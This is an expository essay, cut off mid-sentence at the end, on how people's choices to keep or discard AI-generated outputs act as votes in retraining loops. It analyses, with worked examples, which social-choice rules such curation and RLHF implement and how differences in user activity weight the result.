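# Whose preferences count when people keep or discard AI outputs online

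## How keeping or discarding an AI output becomes a vote

Curation is the choice people make when they keep, share, rate or accept some AI outputs and drop others, in cases where the choice affects what later models learn from. For example, the image generator Midjourney returns four images for each description a person types. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who typed "butterfly going to the bathroom" and upscaled one of the four results, which means asking for a larger version. Only upscaled images went into the public JourneyDB dataset, and *JourneyDB* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2023) reports gathering 4,692,751 of them. Two years later, the chip maker AMD trained an image model on 25 million pictures, including 4.4 million from JourneyDB (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2025, *E-MMDiT*).

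Midjourney users' clicks influenced the images AMD's model produces, though nobody asked those users what the model should draw. Like a ballot in an election, each click had only a slight effect, and only in combination with many others. A curator is a person whose choice affects which outputs are kept, the counterpart of a voter.

### The retraining loop

A model generates outputs, people select some of them, and developers train the next model on the selection, often mixed with other material such as photographs. People then select from the new model's outputs, and the cycle repeats.

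Repeated selection can turn a modest preference into near-total dominance, even if nobody's taste changes. If a model produces warm-toned and cold-toned pictures equally often, and people keep 60 percent of the warm ones and 40 percent of the cold ones, then 60 percent of the kept pictures are warm. If each new model exactly reproduces the mix of pictures kept in the previous round, and people's keeping habits stay the same, the warm share rises to 69 percent after the second round, 77 percent after the third and 98 percent after the tenth. Outside data limits this drift. If half of every training set consists of other pictures, evenly split between warm and cold, the warm share settles at about 59 percent.

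Ferbach and colleagues proved a far more general result of this kind, in which curation optimises a reward that all curators share. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) considers the case in which seeing a model's outputs gradually changes what people like.

In the JourneyDB case, Midjourney's users made the choices and AMD trained the model, so the process is a chain rather than a closed loop. The loop closes when people select from the new model's pictures and those selections are used for further training. Even without a closed loop, the arrangement is politically odd because the curators' choices shape a model they may never use, while the people who do use it had no part in choosing.

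### Three routes into training

Publication on the web is the most visible route. Midjourney's users worked in a public channel on the chat platform Discord, where a bot answered their prompts and they asked it to upscale the images they preferred. Sun and colleagues downloaded the channel's history with a standard export tool to build JourneyDB, which developers still use. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Uni* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the image sources for a new NVIDIA model. Web crawlers also collect, less systematically, the generated pictures and paragraphs that people post, but not the ones they threw away.

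Companies can also train models directly on their own product logs. A firm that runs a coding assistant can record which suggestions programmers accept, and a firm that runs a chatbot can record which answers get a thumbs-up. These choices can quickly affect the next version because the same company owns the model, the interface and the log. The log can also include rejected outputs, which a web crawler would miss.

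Ratings affect training less directly, through a filter. People score a set of images, and developers train a small model to predict those scores. The model then scores millions of images that no person has rated, and developers discard those below a threshold. Raters therefore influence the selection of far more images than they saw. Ferbach and colleagues point to the LAION-Aesthetics datasets, whose images were selected by a model trained on human ratings.

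People's choices can reach a single model by more than one of these routes. *aMUSEd* (2024) describes an image model whose developers fine-tuned one version on JourneyDB and web images with an aesthetic score above 6. Li and colleagues likewise combined JourneyDB with other sources and removed pictures with low aesthetic scores. In both cases, JourneyDB reflected the favourites people had picked on Discord, while the aesthetic scores reflected the tastes of the people who had supplied the underlying ratings.

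### Four questions to ask of any vote

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* defines a ballot as the information a voter hands in, a profile as the collection of all ballots, and a voting method as a function that turns each possible profile into a group decision. A voting method is one kind of aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one collective result. To describe such a rule, one has to know who can vote, what a ballot can express, how much each ballot weighs, and how the ballots are counted. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, ask similar questions about training chatbots: which people judge the outputs, by what criteria, and how developers combine the judgements.

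An election has officials who settle these matters in advance. JourneyDB had none, yet each question has an answer.

The voters were people who used the public Discord channel and whose pictures were there when the researchers exported its history. Users of other image generators had no vote in that part of the dataset. The researchers also left out every picture users had made from another picture instead of from text alone. They wanted clean pairs of text and image for technical reasons, but this disregarded the choices of people who worked that way.

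A request to upscale an image counted as a vote for it over the others on the screen, but did not show how strong the preference was or what it was based on. A user who disliked all four images could only leave without upscaling any, and the dataset does not record that.

Every kept image counted once, so a person who upscaled 500 images counted 500 times as much as a person who upscaled one. Voting theorists usually require a method to be anonymous, meaning that the result depends only on how many voters cast each ballot. Curation is anonymous in a different sense, because it counts decisions instead of people and ignores who made each one. A group's activity weight is its share of all the decisions that reach training, which can differ greatly from its share of the population.

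Developers then change the weights again, often for reasons unrelated to preferences. Shen and colleagues trained first on all 25 million pictures, of which JourneyDB made up about 18 percent. For the next stage they used only the synthetic images, because many of the real photographs contained areas blurred for privacy. This raised JourneyDB's share to about 32 percent, nearly doubling the weight of Midjourney's users.

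Training counts the votes, because a generative model learns to produce outputs roughly as often as similar ones occur in its data. The result is a set of probabilities, not a single winner. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, likewise view a language model as a probabilistic social choice function, which is a rule that takes in people's preferences and returns a probability for each option. Curation also differs from ordinary elections because the model supplies the candidates, so the result of one round determines the candidates in the next.

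A person's choice may reflect habit, tiredness or the options on the screen rather than a settled preference. *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter, describes a smart pantry that records its owner always choosing Doritos, although the owner might prefer healthier food but give in when Doritos are there.

### Five rules and one set of voters

Which option wins depends on the counting rule as well as on the voters. An example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues shows this. Five people rank three colours, which can stand for three versions of the same picture. Two people rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last.

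Under approval voting, each voter accepts or rejects each option, and the option with the most acceptances wins. Keeping or discarding an AI output has the same form, since a person says yes or no to one output without ranking it against others. The result depends on how easily people say yes, even when their rankings stay the same. If all five voters accept only their favourite, blue wins with three acceptances to red's two. If they accept their top two, red wins with five, ahead of blue with three and green with two. Unlike approval voters, who see every candidate on the ballot, a curator judges only the outputs the model happens to show.

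The Borda count scores each option by how often voters prefer it to the others. If five people rank red, blue and green, each colour is in ten comparisons, two per person. In this example, red wins seven, blue six and green two, so red wins the election, largely because all five people rank it above green. Without green, blue beats red by three to two, although nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. A Borda winner can therefore depend on which other options were available, which matters when a model determines what people can compare.

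A Condorcet winner is an option that a majority prefers to each other option in head-to-head comparison. Here it is blue, which beats both red and green by three to two. Unlike Borda's method, Condorcet's criterion does not take into account the size of each victory. Theorists have argued since the eighteenth century over which is the better guide to what a group wants.

Some profiles have no Condorcet winner. Suppose there are only three voters, and two prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. Each colour then loses to another by majority. A maximal lottery deals with this by assigning the options probabilities that no single option, and no other set of probabilities, beats by majority on average. Here each colour gets a probability of one third. Where a Condorcet winner exists, the lottery picks it with certainty, so the five original voters get blue every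 time.

Nash welfare requires more information than a ranking because it uses utilities, which are numbers for how much each person gains from a result. It is the product of everyone's utilities, each raised to the power of that person's weight. The product is zero if any one person gets nothing, so maximising it favours compromises or shared time over one side always winning. Suppose each of the five gains 1 from a favourite and 0 from anything else, and all have equal weight. The product is highest when blue appears 60 percent of the time and red 40 percent. If a second choice is worth half as much as a first, red becomes an acceptable compromise for the blue supporters, and the best mixture is 80 percent red and 20 percent blue. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) applies the related Nash bargaining solution, which measures each side's gain relative to what it would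 have had without an agreement, to curators with different tastes.

Weighting people by how many decisions they make can overturn any of these results. If the two people who prefer red each make twice as many decisions as each of the other three, they are still 40 percent of the voters but hold four sevenths, or 57 percent, of the weight. Red then wins every weighted head-to-head contest and becomes the Condorcet winner.

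### The Bradley-Terry model and RLHF

Real people are less consistent than voters in an example. Shown the same two images twice, a person may choose differently. Theorists usually describe this with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each output a reward, a number for how much a given curator values it, and makes the chance of choosing an output proportional to the exponential of its reward. For two outputs A and B with rewards r(A) and r(B), the chance of choosing A is

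exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

The chance that the curator keeps A depends only on the difference between the two rewards. It is 50 percent if the rewards are equal and 73 percent if A's is one point higher. The formula extends to any candidate pool, the set of K outputs that a curator sees together, if the denominator sums over all K outputs. If four images have rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0, their chances of being kept are about 53, 20, 20 and 7 percent, so the curator keeps an image other than the best one nearly half the time.

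The same Bradley-Terry model is central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which companies deliberately train chatbots on human judgements. A company recruits annotators, usually paid, who compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Engineers then fit a reward model, a program that assigns a score to any answer, so that the Bradley-Terry formula applied to its scores predicts the annotators' choices as closely as possible. Finally, they adjust the chatbot to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from the version they started with.

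*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that fitting one score per answer treats annotators as interchangeable. If six in ten annotators prefer one answer and four in ten prefer another, the standard method treats the split as noise around a common opinion, when it may be a real disagreement between two groups. RLHF thus aggregates preferences too, whether or not its designers think of it as voting.

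RLHF gives the developer more knowledge and control than curation does. In RLHF, the company chooses the annotators, writes their instructions and keeps both the preferred and rejected answers. A developer who downloads a dataset of kept images has no reward model or rejected images, and may not know that the images reflect a preference. Yet ordinary training on that dataset also makes the preferred kinds of output more likely.

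### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Mathematical proofs can establish which rule an idealised retraining loop carries out and how activity enters the weights, provided people choose as the proof assumes. Experiments with simulated curators and with people can test whether the result holds for imperfect models and less orderly choices. Records of image datasets and product logs are better evidence of what has reached training in practice, but they seldom identify the people behind the clicks. Usage counts and surveys describe those people but don't trace their decisions into any particular model. Documents on annotator pools, and on systems where people vote openly under a published rule, allow comparisons with curation. Whether a person who clicks more should also count for more is a moral question that requires an argument about fairness as well as facts about who clicks.

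## Mathematical results on which voting rule curation carries out

The same people with the same tastes can lead a retraining loop to different results depending on what kind of choice a website gives them. One example has three kinds of output, A, B and C, and two groups of curators. Group 1 makes 60 percent of the decisions and values A, B and C at 10, 1 and 4. Group 2 makes the other 40 percent and values them at 1, 10 and 4. A is the majority's favourite, B is the minority's, and C is a compromise. In a second version of the example, the only change is that both groups value C at 7.

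When people judge outputs one at a time, they keep each one with probability equal to its value divided by 10. Members of group 1 therefore keep every A, a tenth of the Bs and four tenths of the Cs. When people pick one output from a pool, they pick each with probability proportional to its value. This is the Bradley-Terry model, where value is the exponential of the reward. The table shows what the AI model produces after many rounds if it initially produces all three outputs and each new model exactly reproduces the mix that people selected.

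| How people choose | If C is worth 4 | If C is worth 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or discard one output at a time | All A | All C |
| One person picks from a large pool | 62% A, 38% B | All C |
| Large pool, with a different judge for each candidate | All A | All C |
| A random person compares a random pair, and the winner replaces the loser | Nearly all A | Nearly all A |

### One taste shared by everyone

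Ferbach and colleagues analysed the simplest case, in which all curators share one reward function r. In each round, curators pick from pools of K outputs by the Bradley-Terry formula. If p(x) is the share of outputs of kind x in this round and p′(x) is the share in the next, then

p′(x) = p(x) · H(x), where H(x) = E[ K · exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + S) ].

S is the sum of exp(r) over the other K − 1 outputs in the pool, and E is the average over what those others might be. H(x) is the factor by which x's share is multiplied in one round. If the winner were picked at random, each candidate would win one time in K, so H(x) is above 1 if x wins more often than that and below 1 if it wins less often. H(x) cannot exceed K, so an output in a pool of four can at most quadruple its share in one round. In a pool of one, nothing changes because there is no choice to make.

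As the pool grows, S gets close to K times the average of exp(r), and the update becomes much simpler:

p′(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)) / E[exp(r)].

Suppose only group 1 existed, and the model began by producing A, B and C equally often. A's value would be twice the average of 5, so its share would double to 67 percent after one round and pass 98 percent after five. With a pool of four, as on Midjourney, A's share would be 57 percent after the first round.

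The simplified update is closely related to RLHF. After t rounds, each output's original share has been multiplied by exp(t · r(x)), apart from a constant that makes the shares add up to one. RLHF penalizes a model by β times its distance from the original model, and the best model under that penalty multiplies each original share by exp(r(x)/β). Ferbach and colleagues point out that the two results are identical when β = 1/t, so ten rounds of curation are equivalent to RLHF with β = 0.1, and a hundred rounds to RLHF with β = 0.01. A team that uses RLHF chooses β and can keep it fixed, but in a retraining loop the equivalent β shrinks with every round without anyone deciding that it should.

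Ferbach and colleagues prove that if no other data is mixed in, the loop ends with only the outputs that have the highest reward. If several outputs tie, they keep their original proportions to one another. The proof requires the first model to produce these outputs at least occasionally, since selection can't introduce anything new. They also show that the average of exp(r) rises in every round by at least (K − 1)/K times its variance, divided by its highest possible value, so progress is fastest when the outputs differ a lot in quality.

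This theorem shows that curation optimises something, but it can't show how curation settles disagreements, because everyone in its setting agrees on what is best. In that case, approval voting, Borda and Condorcet all choose the same winner.

### Keeping or discarding one output at a time

Now let the groups differ, and let each person judge a single output. Write q₁ and q₂ for the groups' shares of all decisions, and k₁(x) and k₂(x) for the chance that a member of each group keeps x. The average keep rate is

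k(x) = q₁ · k₁(x) + q₂ · k₂(x).

If the model shows people 1,000 outputs, 1,000 · p(x) of them are of kind x, and a fraction k(x) of those survive. The next model reproduces the mix of survivors, so

p′(x) = p(x) · k(x) / (average of k over all outputs).

Because the denominator is the same for every output, the ratio of A's share to B's is multiplied by k(A)/k(B) in each round, and by (k(A)/k(B))^t over t rounds. Even a tiny advantage compounds until only the output with the highest average keep rate remains.

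That output is the approval winner. If each person keeps exactly the outputs they find acceptable, k(x) is the fraction of people who approve of x, with each person weighted by how many decisions they make. If people are less consistent, k(x) is the expected value of that fraction.

In the example, the average keep rates are:

- A: 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64
- B: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.46
- C: 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.40

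Starting from equal shares, A's share rises to 43 percent after one round and 96 percent after ten. If both groups value C at 7, its keep rate is 0.70, higher than A's 0.64, so C takes over instead. This happens slowly because the two rates are close, with C reaching 70 percent after ten rounds and 99 percent after about fifty.

This rule adds up raw keep rates, so a majority that keeps few outputs can lose to a minority that keeps many. Suppose group 1 kept everything half as often as before but still ranked the outputs the same way. In the original version, A's average would fall to 0.34 and B's to 0.43, so B would win.

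### One person picks from a large pool

Picking one output from many removes this effect, because every pick counts equally, however enthusiastic or reluctant the person was. If a member of group 2 valued everything ten times as highly, their chances of picking each output would stay the same.

With large pools, each group's picks follow the simplified update from the single-taste case, and the training set combines them in proportion to q₁ and q₂. Writing v₁(x) and v₂(x) for the groups' values, and E[v₁] and E[v₂] for the average value each group gets from the current model, the update is

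p′(x) = p(x) · M(x), where M(x) = q₁ · v₁(x)/E[v₁] + q₂ · v₂(x)/E[v₂].

Dividing by each group's average value protects minorities. Suppose the model produces almost nothing but A. The average value is then about 10 for group 1 and about 1 for group 2. The growth factor for B is 0.6 × 1/10 + 0.4 × 10/1, or 4.06, so B's small share roughly quadruples in the next round. This happens because members of group 2 who see a single B among many As are ten times as likely to pick the B as any one of the As.

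*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* proves that in this setting, when the two groups' tastes are well separated, the model ends up producing only the two sets of favourites. The theorem assumes that these sets don't overlap, that each group values the other's favourites much less than its own, and that every other output becomes less common in every round. The further apart the tastes are, the closer the split between the two sets comes to q₁ and q₂, which here would be 60 to 40.

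Tastes rarely differ that much. In the example, group 1 occasionally picks B because it values B at 1 rather than 0. The paper calls this leakage and bounds how far it can move the split. With values of 10 and 1, A's final share must lie between about 56 and 67 percent.

The paper also shows that the 60–40 split is a weighted Nash bargaining solution. Let α be the share of the model's output that goes to group 1's favourites. Each side measures its gain against the worst case, in which the model produces only the other side's favourites. Group 1's gain is then proportional to α, and group 2's to 1 − α. The weighted product of the gains is proportional to

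α^q · (1 − α)^(1 − q), with q = q₁,

which is highest when α = q. How strongly each group feels affects the product only by a constant, so it drops out. With such separate tastes, the bargain amounts to taking turns, and a lottery that let a random curator decide each output would give the same split.

The theorem doesn't cover a good compromise, because it applies only when every output except the two favourites loses share. When C is worth 7 and the model starts with equal shares, each group gets an average value of 6, so C's share grows by a factor of 7/6 in the first round.

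#### What the update maximises in general

A more general result needs no assumption about how far apart the tastes are. Consider the quantity

W(p) = Σ qᵢ · log E[vᵢ],

which adds up, over all groups, the logarithm of the average value each group gets from the model, weighted by its share of the decisions. If the share of x rises slightly, W changes at the rate Σ qᵢ · vᵢ(x)/E[vᵢ]. This is exactly the growth factor M(x). Retraining therefore multiplies each output's share by how much that output contributes to W at the margin.

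W is concave, so it has no separate local peaks. A mix maximises W if every output in it has a growth factor of exactly 1 and every output missing from it has a growth factor of 1 or less. Any mix that contains all the outputs and no longer changes meets these conditions. A model that produces only A would also keep producing only A forever, even if adding some B would raise W, but only because there is no B for anyone to pick.

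Showing that the loop reaches the maximum requires a further proof, which has existed in investment theory since the 1980s. *An algorithm for maximizing expected log investment return* (Cover, 1984) considers how an investor can divide money among stocks to maximize the average logarithm of the return. The algorithm starts with some division, replaces it with the division the investor should expect to hold after one period of gains and losses, and repeats this step. Its formula is the same as the curation update, with outputs in place of stocks, the model's mix in place of the portfolio, groups of curators in place of states of the market, and value in place of return.

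*Variance Reduction Methods for Dirichlet Expectations* (2026) restates Cover's result that if every share is positive at the start, W rises in each step and converges to its maximum. Lin, Cheng and Li (2021) show in *Maximum-Likelihood Quantum State Tomography by Cover's Method with Non-Asymptotic Analysis* that if D outputs start with equal shares, W at the average of the first n mixes is within log(D)/n of its maximum. For three outputs, averaging the first 110 mixes is enough to bring W within 0.01 of the maximum.

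W is the logarithm of Nash welfare, with each group's average value as its utility. Picking one output from a large pool therefore maximises Nash welfare, whether or not the tastes are well separated.

The example can now be solved exactly. Leave C out at first, and let a be A's share. Group 1 gets an average value of 10a + (1 − a), or 1 + 9a, and group 2 gets 10 − 9a. W is highest when

0.6 × 9/(1 + 9a) = 0.4 × 9/(10 − 9a),

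which gives a = 5.6/9, or about 62 percent. The groups' average values are then 6.6 and 4.4. To check whether C could survive in this mix, compute its growth factor: 0.6 × 4/6.6 + 0.4 × 4/4.4 is about 0.73. This is below 1, so C dies out and the final mix is 62 percent A and 38 percent B.

When C is worth 7, its growth factor in that mix is 1.27, so it grows. Once the model produces only C, both groups get 7. A's growth factor is then (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1)/7, or 0.91, and B's is 0.66, so neither can return. The change happens over a fairly narrow range of values for C. C starts to survive above 5.5, which is what each group would get from an even mix of A and B, and takes over completely at 6.4.

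#### Two limits on the compromise

Nash welfare can eliminate a small group's favourite option, despite its reputation for fairness to minorities. If q is group 1's share of the decisions and C is worth 4, A's final share is (11q − 1)/9, which reaches 100 percent when q is 10/11. A minority with less than about 9 percent of the decisions therefore loses its favourite, B, entirely, because the majority's indifference towards B outweighs the minority's enthusiasm for it.

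The rule also favours compromises less than one might expect from the phrase "Nash welfare", because utility here means the exponential of the reward. A value of 10 corresponds to a reward of 2.3, 4 to 1.4, and 1 to 0. C gives each group 60 percent of the reward its favourite would give, and maximising the weighted product of average rewards would select C alone. The exponential widens the gap between good and excellent, so curators get two favourites in turn instead of something they all find fairly good. Whether this fairly represents what people want depends on whether their chance of clicking measures how much they benefit, which the mathematics can't establish.

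#### Small pools favour the majority

Real pools are seldom large. Suppose the model produces only A and B, and people see two outputs at a time. Their pick matters only if the pair contains one of each. A then wins with probability 0.6 × 10/11 + 0.4 × 1/11, or 58 percent. This probability stays the same however rare B becomes, so A's share grows in every round until only A is left.

With four outputs at a time, the same calculation has to cover pools with one, two or three As, and the loop settles at about 73 percent A and 27 percent B. As pools get larger, A's share approaches the 62 percent found above. This is because people in the minority can keep a B only if they see one, and a pool of two rarely contains a B when most outputs are A.

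*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* proves that the difference between a pool of K outputs and an unlimited pool shrinks roughly as the square root of log(K)/K. This suggests that the difference is small for pools of hundreds, but we can infer little from it about Midjourney's pools of four images. The number of images an interface shows can thus determine whether a minority's taste survives.

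### A different judge for every candidate

People's tastes can vary in another way. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, add a random term ε to the reward of every candidate, to represent both differences between people and one person's changes of mood. They draw this term independently for each output in the pool. The result depends on

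Q(x) = E[exp(r(x) + ε(x))],

the average of the exponentiated utility over all possible values of the random term. For large pools, the update is p′(x) = p(x) · Q(x)/E[Q], and the loop ends with only the outputs that have the highest Q.

In the example, independent draws mean that one randomly chosen curator scores the first candidate, another scores the second, and so on. A's Q is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1, or 6.4, while B's is 4.6 and C's is 4. A eventually becomes the only output, or C does if it is worth 7. These Q values are ten times the average keep rates under keep-or-discard, and the two updates have the same form. The theorem of Zhao and colleagues therefore also rigorously proves that keep-or-discard converges, with the average keep rate in place of Q.

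The only difference from the Nash result is who judges the candidates. If one person judges the whole pool, a judge from the minority is ten times as likely to pick a given B as a given A. If each candidate has its own judge, the candidate with the most enthusiastic judge wins, and no group's scores are compared with what that group usually gets.

Because Q averages the exponentials of people's rewards, it favors outputs that a few people like very much. An output with a reward of 5 for one person in ten and 0 for everyone else has a Q of 15.7. An output with a reward of 2.7 for everyone has a Q of 14.9 and disappears, although its average reward is more than five times as high.

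Zhao and colleagues describe their model as one of heterogeneous curators, but it fits Midjourney poorly, because each user there judges all four images by the same taste. The model is closer to a site where different people see different pictures and the most popular ones rise. For pools of limited size, their proof also requires the random term to have the same distribution for every output. This excludes the disagreement in the example, where one group likes A and the other likes B. This leaves only noise that affects all outputs alike, so the loop ends with the highest r, just as if everybody had the same taste.

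### Random voters and random pairs

All the rules so far depend on how much people like each option. Brandl and Brandt (2021), in *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*, describe a procedure that uses only which of two options a person prefers. An urn contains many balls, each labelled with an option. In each step, a random voter draws two balls, relabels the one with the less preferred option to match the other, and puts both back. With a small probability, called the mutation rate, someone instead draws one ball and gives it a random label.

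If the mutation rate is low enough and the urn is large enough, the mix of balls provably stays close to a maximal lottery nearly all the time, whatever the starting mix. The mutation rate can't be zero, because then every label except one would eventually vanish from the urn by chance, and none could return.

In the example, group 1 prefers A to both B and C, so A wins both comparisons by 60 to 40. That makes A the Condorcet winner, and the maximal lottery gives it all the probability. With one random relabelling in every hundred steps and a very large urn, A settles at about 98 percent. Raising C's value from 4 to 7 makes C nearly as good as everyone's favourite, but the result stays the same because group 1 still prefers A to C and group 2 still prefers C to A.

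Few people need to take part for the Condorcet winner to fill most of the urn. Brandl and Brandt simulated 900 voters, two thirds of whom preferred one option (the Condorcet winner) to each of the other two, with 50 balls in the urn and a mutation rate of 2 percent. Only 160 voters had made a comparison by the 177th round, and from then on at least 45 of the balls carried the Condorcet winner's label in all but three rounds. If the options form a cycle, in which each beats one rival and loses to the other by the same margin, each label's share of the balls fluctuates around one third.

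The majority's favourite takes over only when winners replace losers and then face further comparisons. If nobody relabels the balls, the urn keeps its equal mix, and each option wins comparisons in proportion to its Borda score. In the example, A would win 40 percent of the comparisons between different options, C 33 percent and B 27 percent. A single round of pairwise voting thus resembles a Borda count, which matters when comparing curation with RLHF.

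#### How closely a retraining loop resembles the urn

The urn's mix of labels corresponds to the mix of outputs a model produces, and relabelling a ball corresponds to a small training update. *Adaptive Preference Aggregation for Recommender Systems* (Heymann, 2025) builds on this parallel by replacing the urn with a neural network, which can learn a separate lottery for each kind of user. Actual retraining differs from the urn in two ways.

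People don't always choose consistently. Brandl and Brandt's voters always choose the option they prefer, however small the difference, but Bradley-Terry curators often choose the other one when the difference is small. Suppose Bradley-Terry curators compare pairs in the example. When C is worth 4, A beats C in 51 percent of comparisons and still wins overall. When C is worth 7, it beats A in 60 percent and takes over completely, because group 2 almost never chooses A over C while group 1 often chooses C over A. So even when curators compare pairs, the strength of their preferences affects the result if it affects how consistently they choose.

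Heymann assumes that each person has fixed preferences and that choices look random only because the system can't tell people apart. Under this assumption, the majority's ranking determines the outcome. If each person's own choices vary, the strength of their preferences matters too. Data on online curators would be needed to tell which assumption describes them better, and the answer determines whether a well-liked compromise can beat a divisive favourite.

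The other difference is that developers usually retrain on a large batch of choices at once. If there is a Condorcet winner, its share still grows in every round. In a cycle, however, the process becomes unstable. For example, if three options start with shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and each beats the next by two to one, the shares after one batch are about 52, 27 and 21 percent. The product of the three shares falls in every round, so the mix swings further and further from equal thirds instead of settling there. Datasets on the web accumulate by adding winners to the urn without removing losers, but Brandl and Brandt note that the mix need not converge in that case either.

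### What the proofs assume

The results for pools and for keep-or-discard assume that the retrained model produces outputs in exactly the proportions that people selected. This requires a model that can represent any mix of outputs, and enough data to measure every share without error. Real models blur similar outputs together, and real datasets are finite. A rare output can therefore vanish by chance, like a label in an urn without mutations, even if the rule would have preserved it.

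The proofs also assume that people's tastes stay fixed and that each group makes the same share of the decisions in every round. The 60 and 40 percent in the example are shares of decisions, not people, and a developer's filter can change them again before training.

Most real models respond to prompts, so each prompt has its own curation loop. Zhao and colleagues show that their results still hold when applied to each prompt separately. The outcome then depends on the majority among people who type similar prompts. A taste that is rare overall may still prevail for the prompts its holders use most.

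### Mixing in reference data

Developers rarely train on curated outputs alone. If a fraction α of every training set comes from a fixed reference source, such as photographs or the first model's outputs, the update becomes

p′(x) = α · p_ref(x) + (1 − α) · p(x) · (growth factor of x).

Every output in the reference data now keeps at least α times its share of that data. Selection still has an effect. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(r) stays above its starting level if the reference data match what the first model produced. They also prove that the model stays within a fixed distance of the reference if the curated fraction is less than 1/K. Under the same condition on the curated fraction, Zhao and colleagues show that the loop settles on the same mix of outputs from any starting point, and that each round multiplies the remaining distance to that mix by at most K ·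 (1 − α).

For pools of four, this means that curated data must make up less than a quarter of the training data. JourneyDB's share of the training data for AMD's image model was below this limit in the first stage and above it in the next, though the model was not part of a closed loop. The loop may well settle above the limit too, but Zhao and colleagues leave that question open for pools of limited size. For unlimited pools, any positive fraction of reference data is enough for the loop to settle, as long as those data include some of the best outputs.

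The final mix then has an explicit formula:

p(x) = p_ref(x) · α / (1 − (1 − α) · Q(x)/c),

where c is the average of Q in the final mix. Since keep-or-discard has the same update, the formula applies there as well. Take the original example, with C worth 4, and let half of every training set be reference data divided equally among the three outputs. Keep-or-discard then ends with 43 percent A, 30 percent B and 27 percent C, where it would otherwise have ended with A alone. Even if only a tenth of the data are reference data, A stops at 81 percent.

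Reference data also make the choice of rule less important. When half of the data come from the reference source, picking from a large pool leads to 41 percent A, 32 percent B and 27 percent C, almost the same as keep-or-discard. The two rules produce very different models only when curated outputs dominate the training data. When reference data make up half, whoever selects them has more influence than the curators.

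Reference data also makes the final mix more stable. Zhao and colleagues prove that without it, an arbitrarily small change in rewards can replace the final mix with a completely different one if some outputs are almost as good as the best. In the keep-or-discard example, A's average keep rate is 0.64. If C's is 0.63, the loop ends with only A, and if C's is 0.65, it ends with only C. If half of the training data came from the reference source, A and C would finish within about one percentage point of each other in both cases. For pools of four outputs and 90 percent reference data, Zhao and colleagues' bound implies that changing every reward by up to 0.1 shifts less than 2 percent of the model's output, however many rounds follow.

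## Mathematical results on how the votes are weighted

The weights of 60 and 40 percent in the A, B, C example are shares of decisions, not of people. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* defines q as how often the curation process applies one preference instead of the other, and suggests that q can represent the relative size of two groups of users. This holds only if members of both groups contribute the same number of decisions to training on average. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) explicitly distinguishes the two meanings for a similar quantity, noting that a group's "population size" may reflect either the number of people or the traffic they generate.

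### From people to decisions

For each group, multiply four numbers:

population share × adoption × decisions per user × chance that a decision reaches training

Adoption is the fraction of a group that uses the service at all. Each group's activity weight, q, is its product divided by the sum of all the groups' products.

Moderate differences between groups can multiply into a large difference in weight. Suppose enthusiasts are a tenth of the population and are four times as likely as other people to use an image generator. Suppose also that they make six times as many decisions as other users, and that each decision is 2.5 times as likely to reach training because they post their favourites publicly. Their combined weight is then 1/9 × 4 × 6 × 2.5, or about 6.7 times everyone else's, so they hold 87 percent of the total.

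In the A, B, C example, suppose group 1 is 60 percent of the people, group 2 is the other 40 percent, and C is worth 4 to both. If members of group 2 decide three times as often, multiplying each group's share of the people by its relative rate of deciding gives 0.6 for group 1 and 1.2 for group 2, so group 2 has two thirds of the weight.

| | Equal activity | Group 2 decides three times as often |
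|---|---|---|
| Group 2's weight | 40% | 67% |
| Average keep rates of A, B and C | 0.64, 0.46, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.70, 0.40 |
| Result of keep-or-discard | All A | All B |
| Result of picking one from a large pool | 62% A, 38% B | 30% A, 70% B |

Under keep-or-discard, the result reverses once members of group 2 decide more than 1.5 times as often as members of group 1. When people pick from a large pool, the result changes gradually, but A still disappears entirely if members of group 2 decide more than 15 times as often, even though 60 percent of the people like A best.

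A developer who wants to estimate these weights has to count all decisions, including those to discard. Suppose everyone is equally active and keep-or-discard selection has already led the model to produce only A. Group 1 then keeps everything it sees and group 2 keeps a tenth, so group 1 accounts for 94 percent of the kept outputs but only 60 percent of the decisions.

RLHF also gives equal weight to each decision rather than each person, unless its designers correct for this. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) treats each comparison in a dataset as a vote, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the training objective as an average over the whole dataset.

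### When activity changes the result

Unequal activity shifts the average result only if active people have different tastes. Under keep-or-discard, if w is the number of decisions a person contributes, the average keep rate of an output is

(average over people) + (covariance of w and the keep rate) / (average of w).

The covariance is positive if active people keep the output more often than others. For B in the example, the average over people is 0.46, and the second term adds 0.24 when group 2 is three times as active. If activity and taste are unrelated, the second term is zero.

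*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports a case in which annotators' activity hardly affected the result. It averages a measure of their responses in two ways, first counting every pair of responses equally and then giving each of an annotator's k pairs a weight of 1/k, so that every annotator counts equally. The two averages differ by less than one point in every category. But *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) found more very active users with niche tastes than expected in three standard datasets for recommender systems. In such data, counting every decision equally gives niche tastes more weight than counting every person equally would.

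#### The effective number of voters

Even if activity and taste are unrelated, a few very active people make the result depend more on chance. Statisticians measure this with the effective number of voters,

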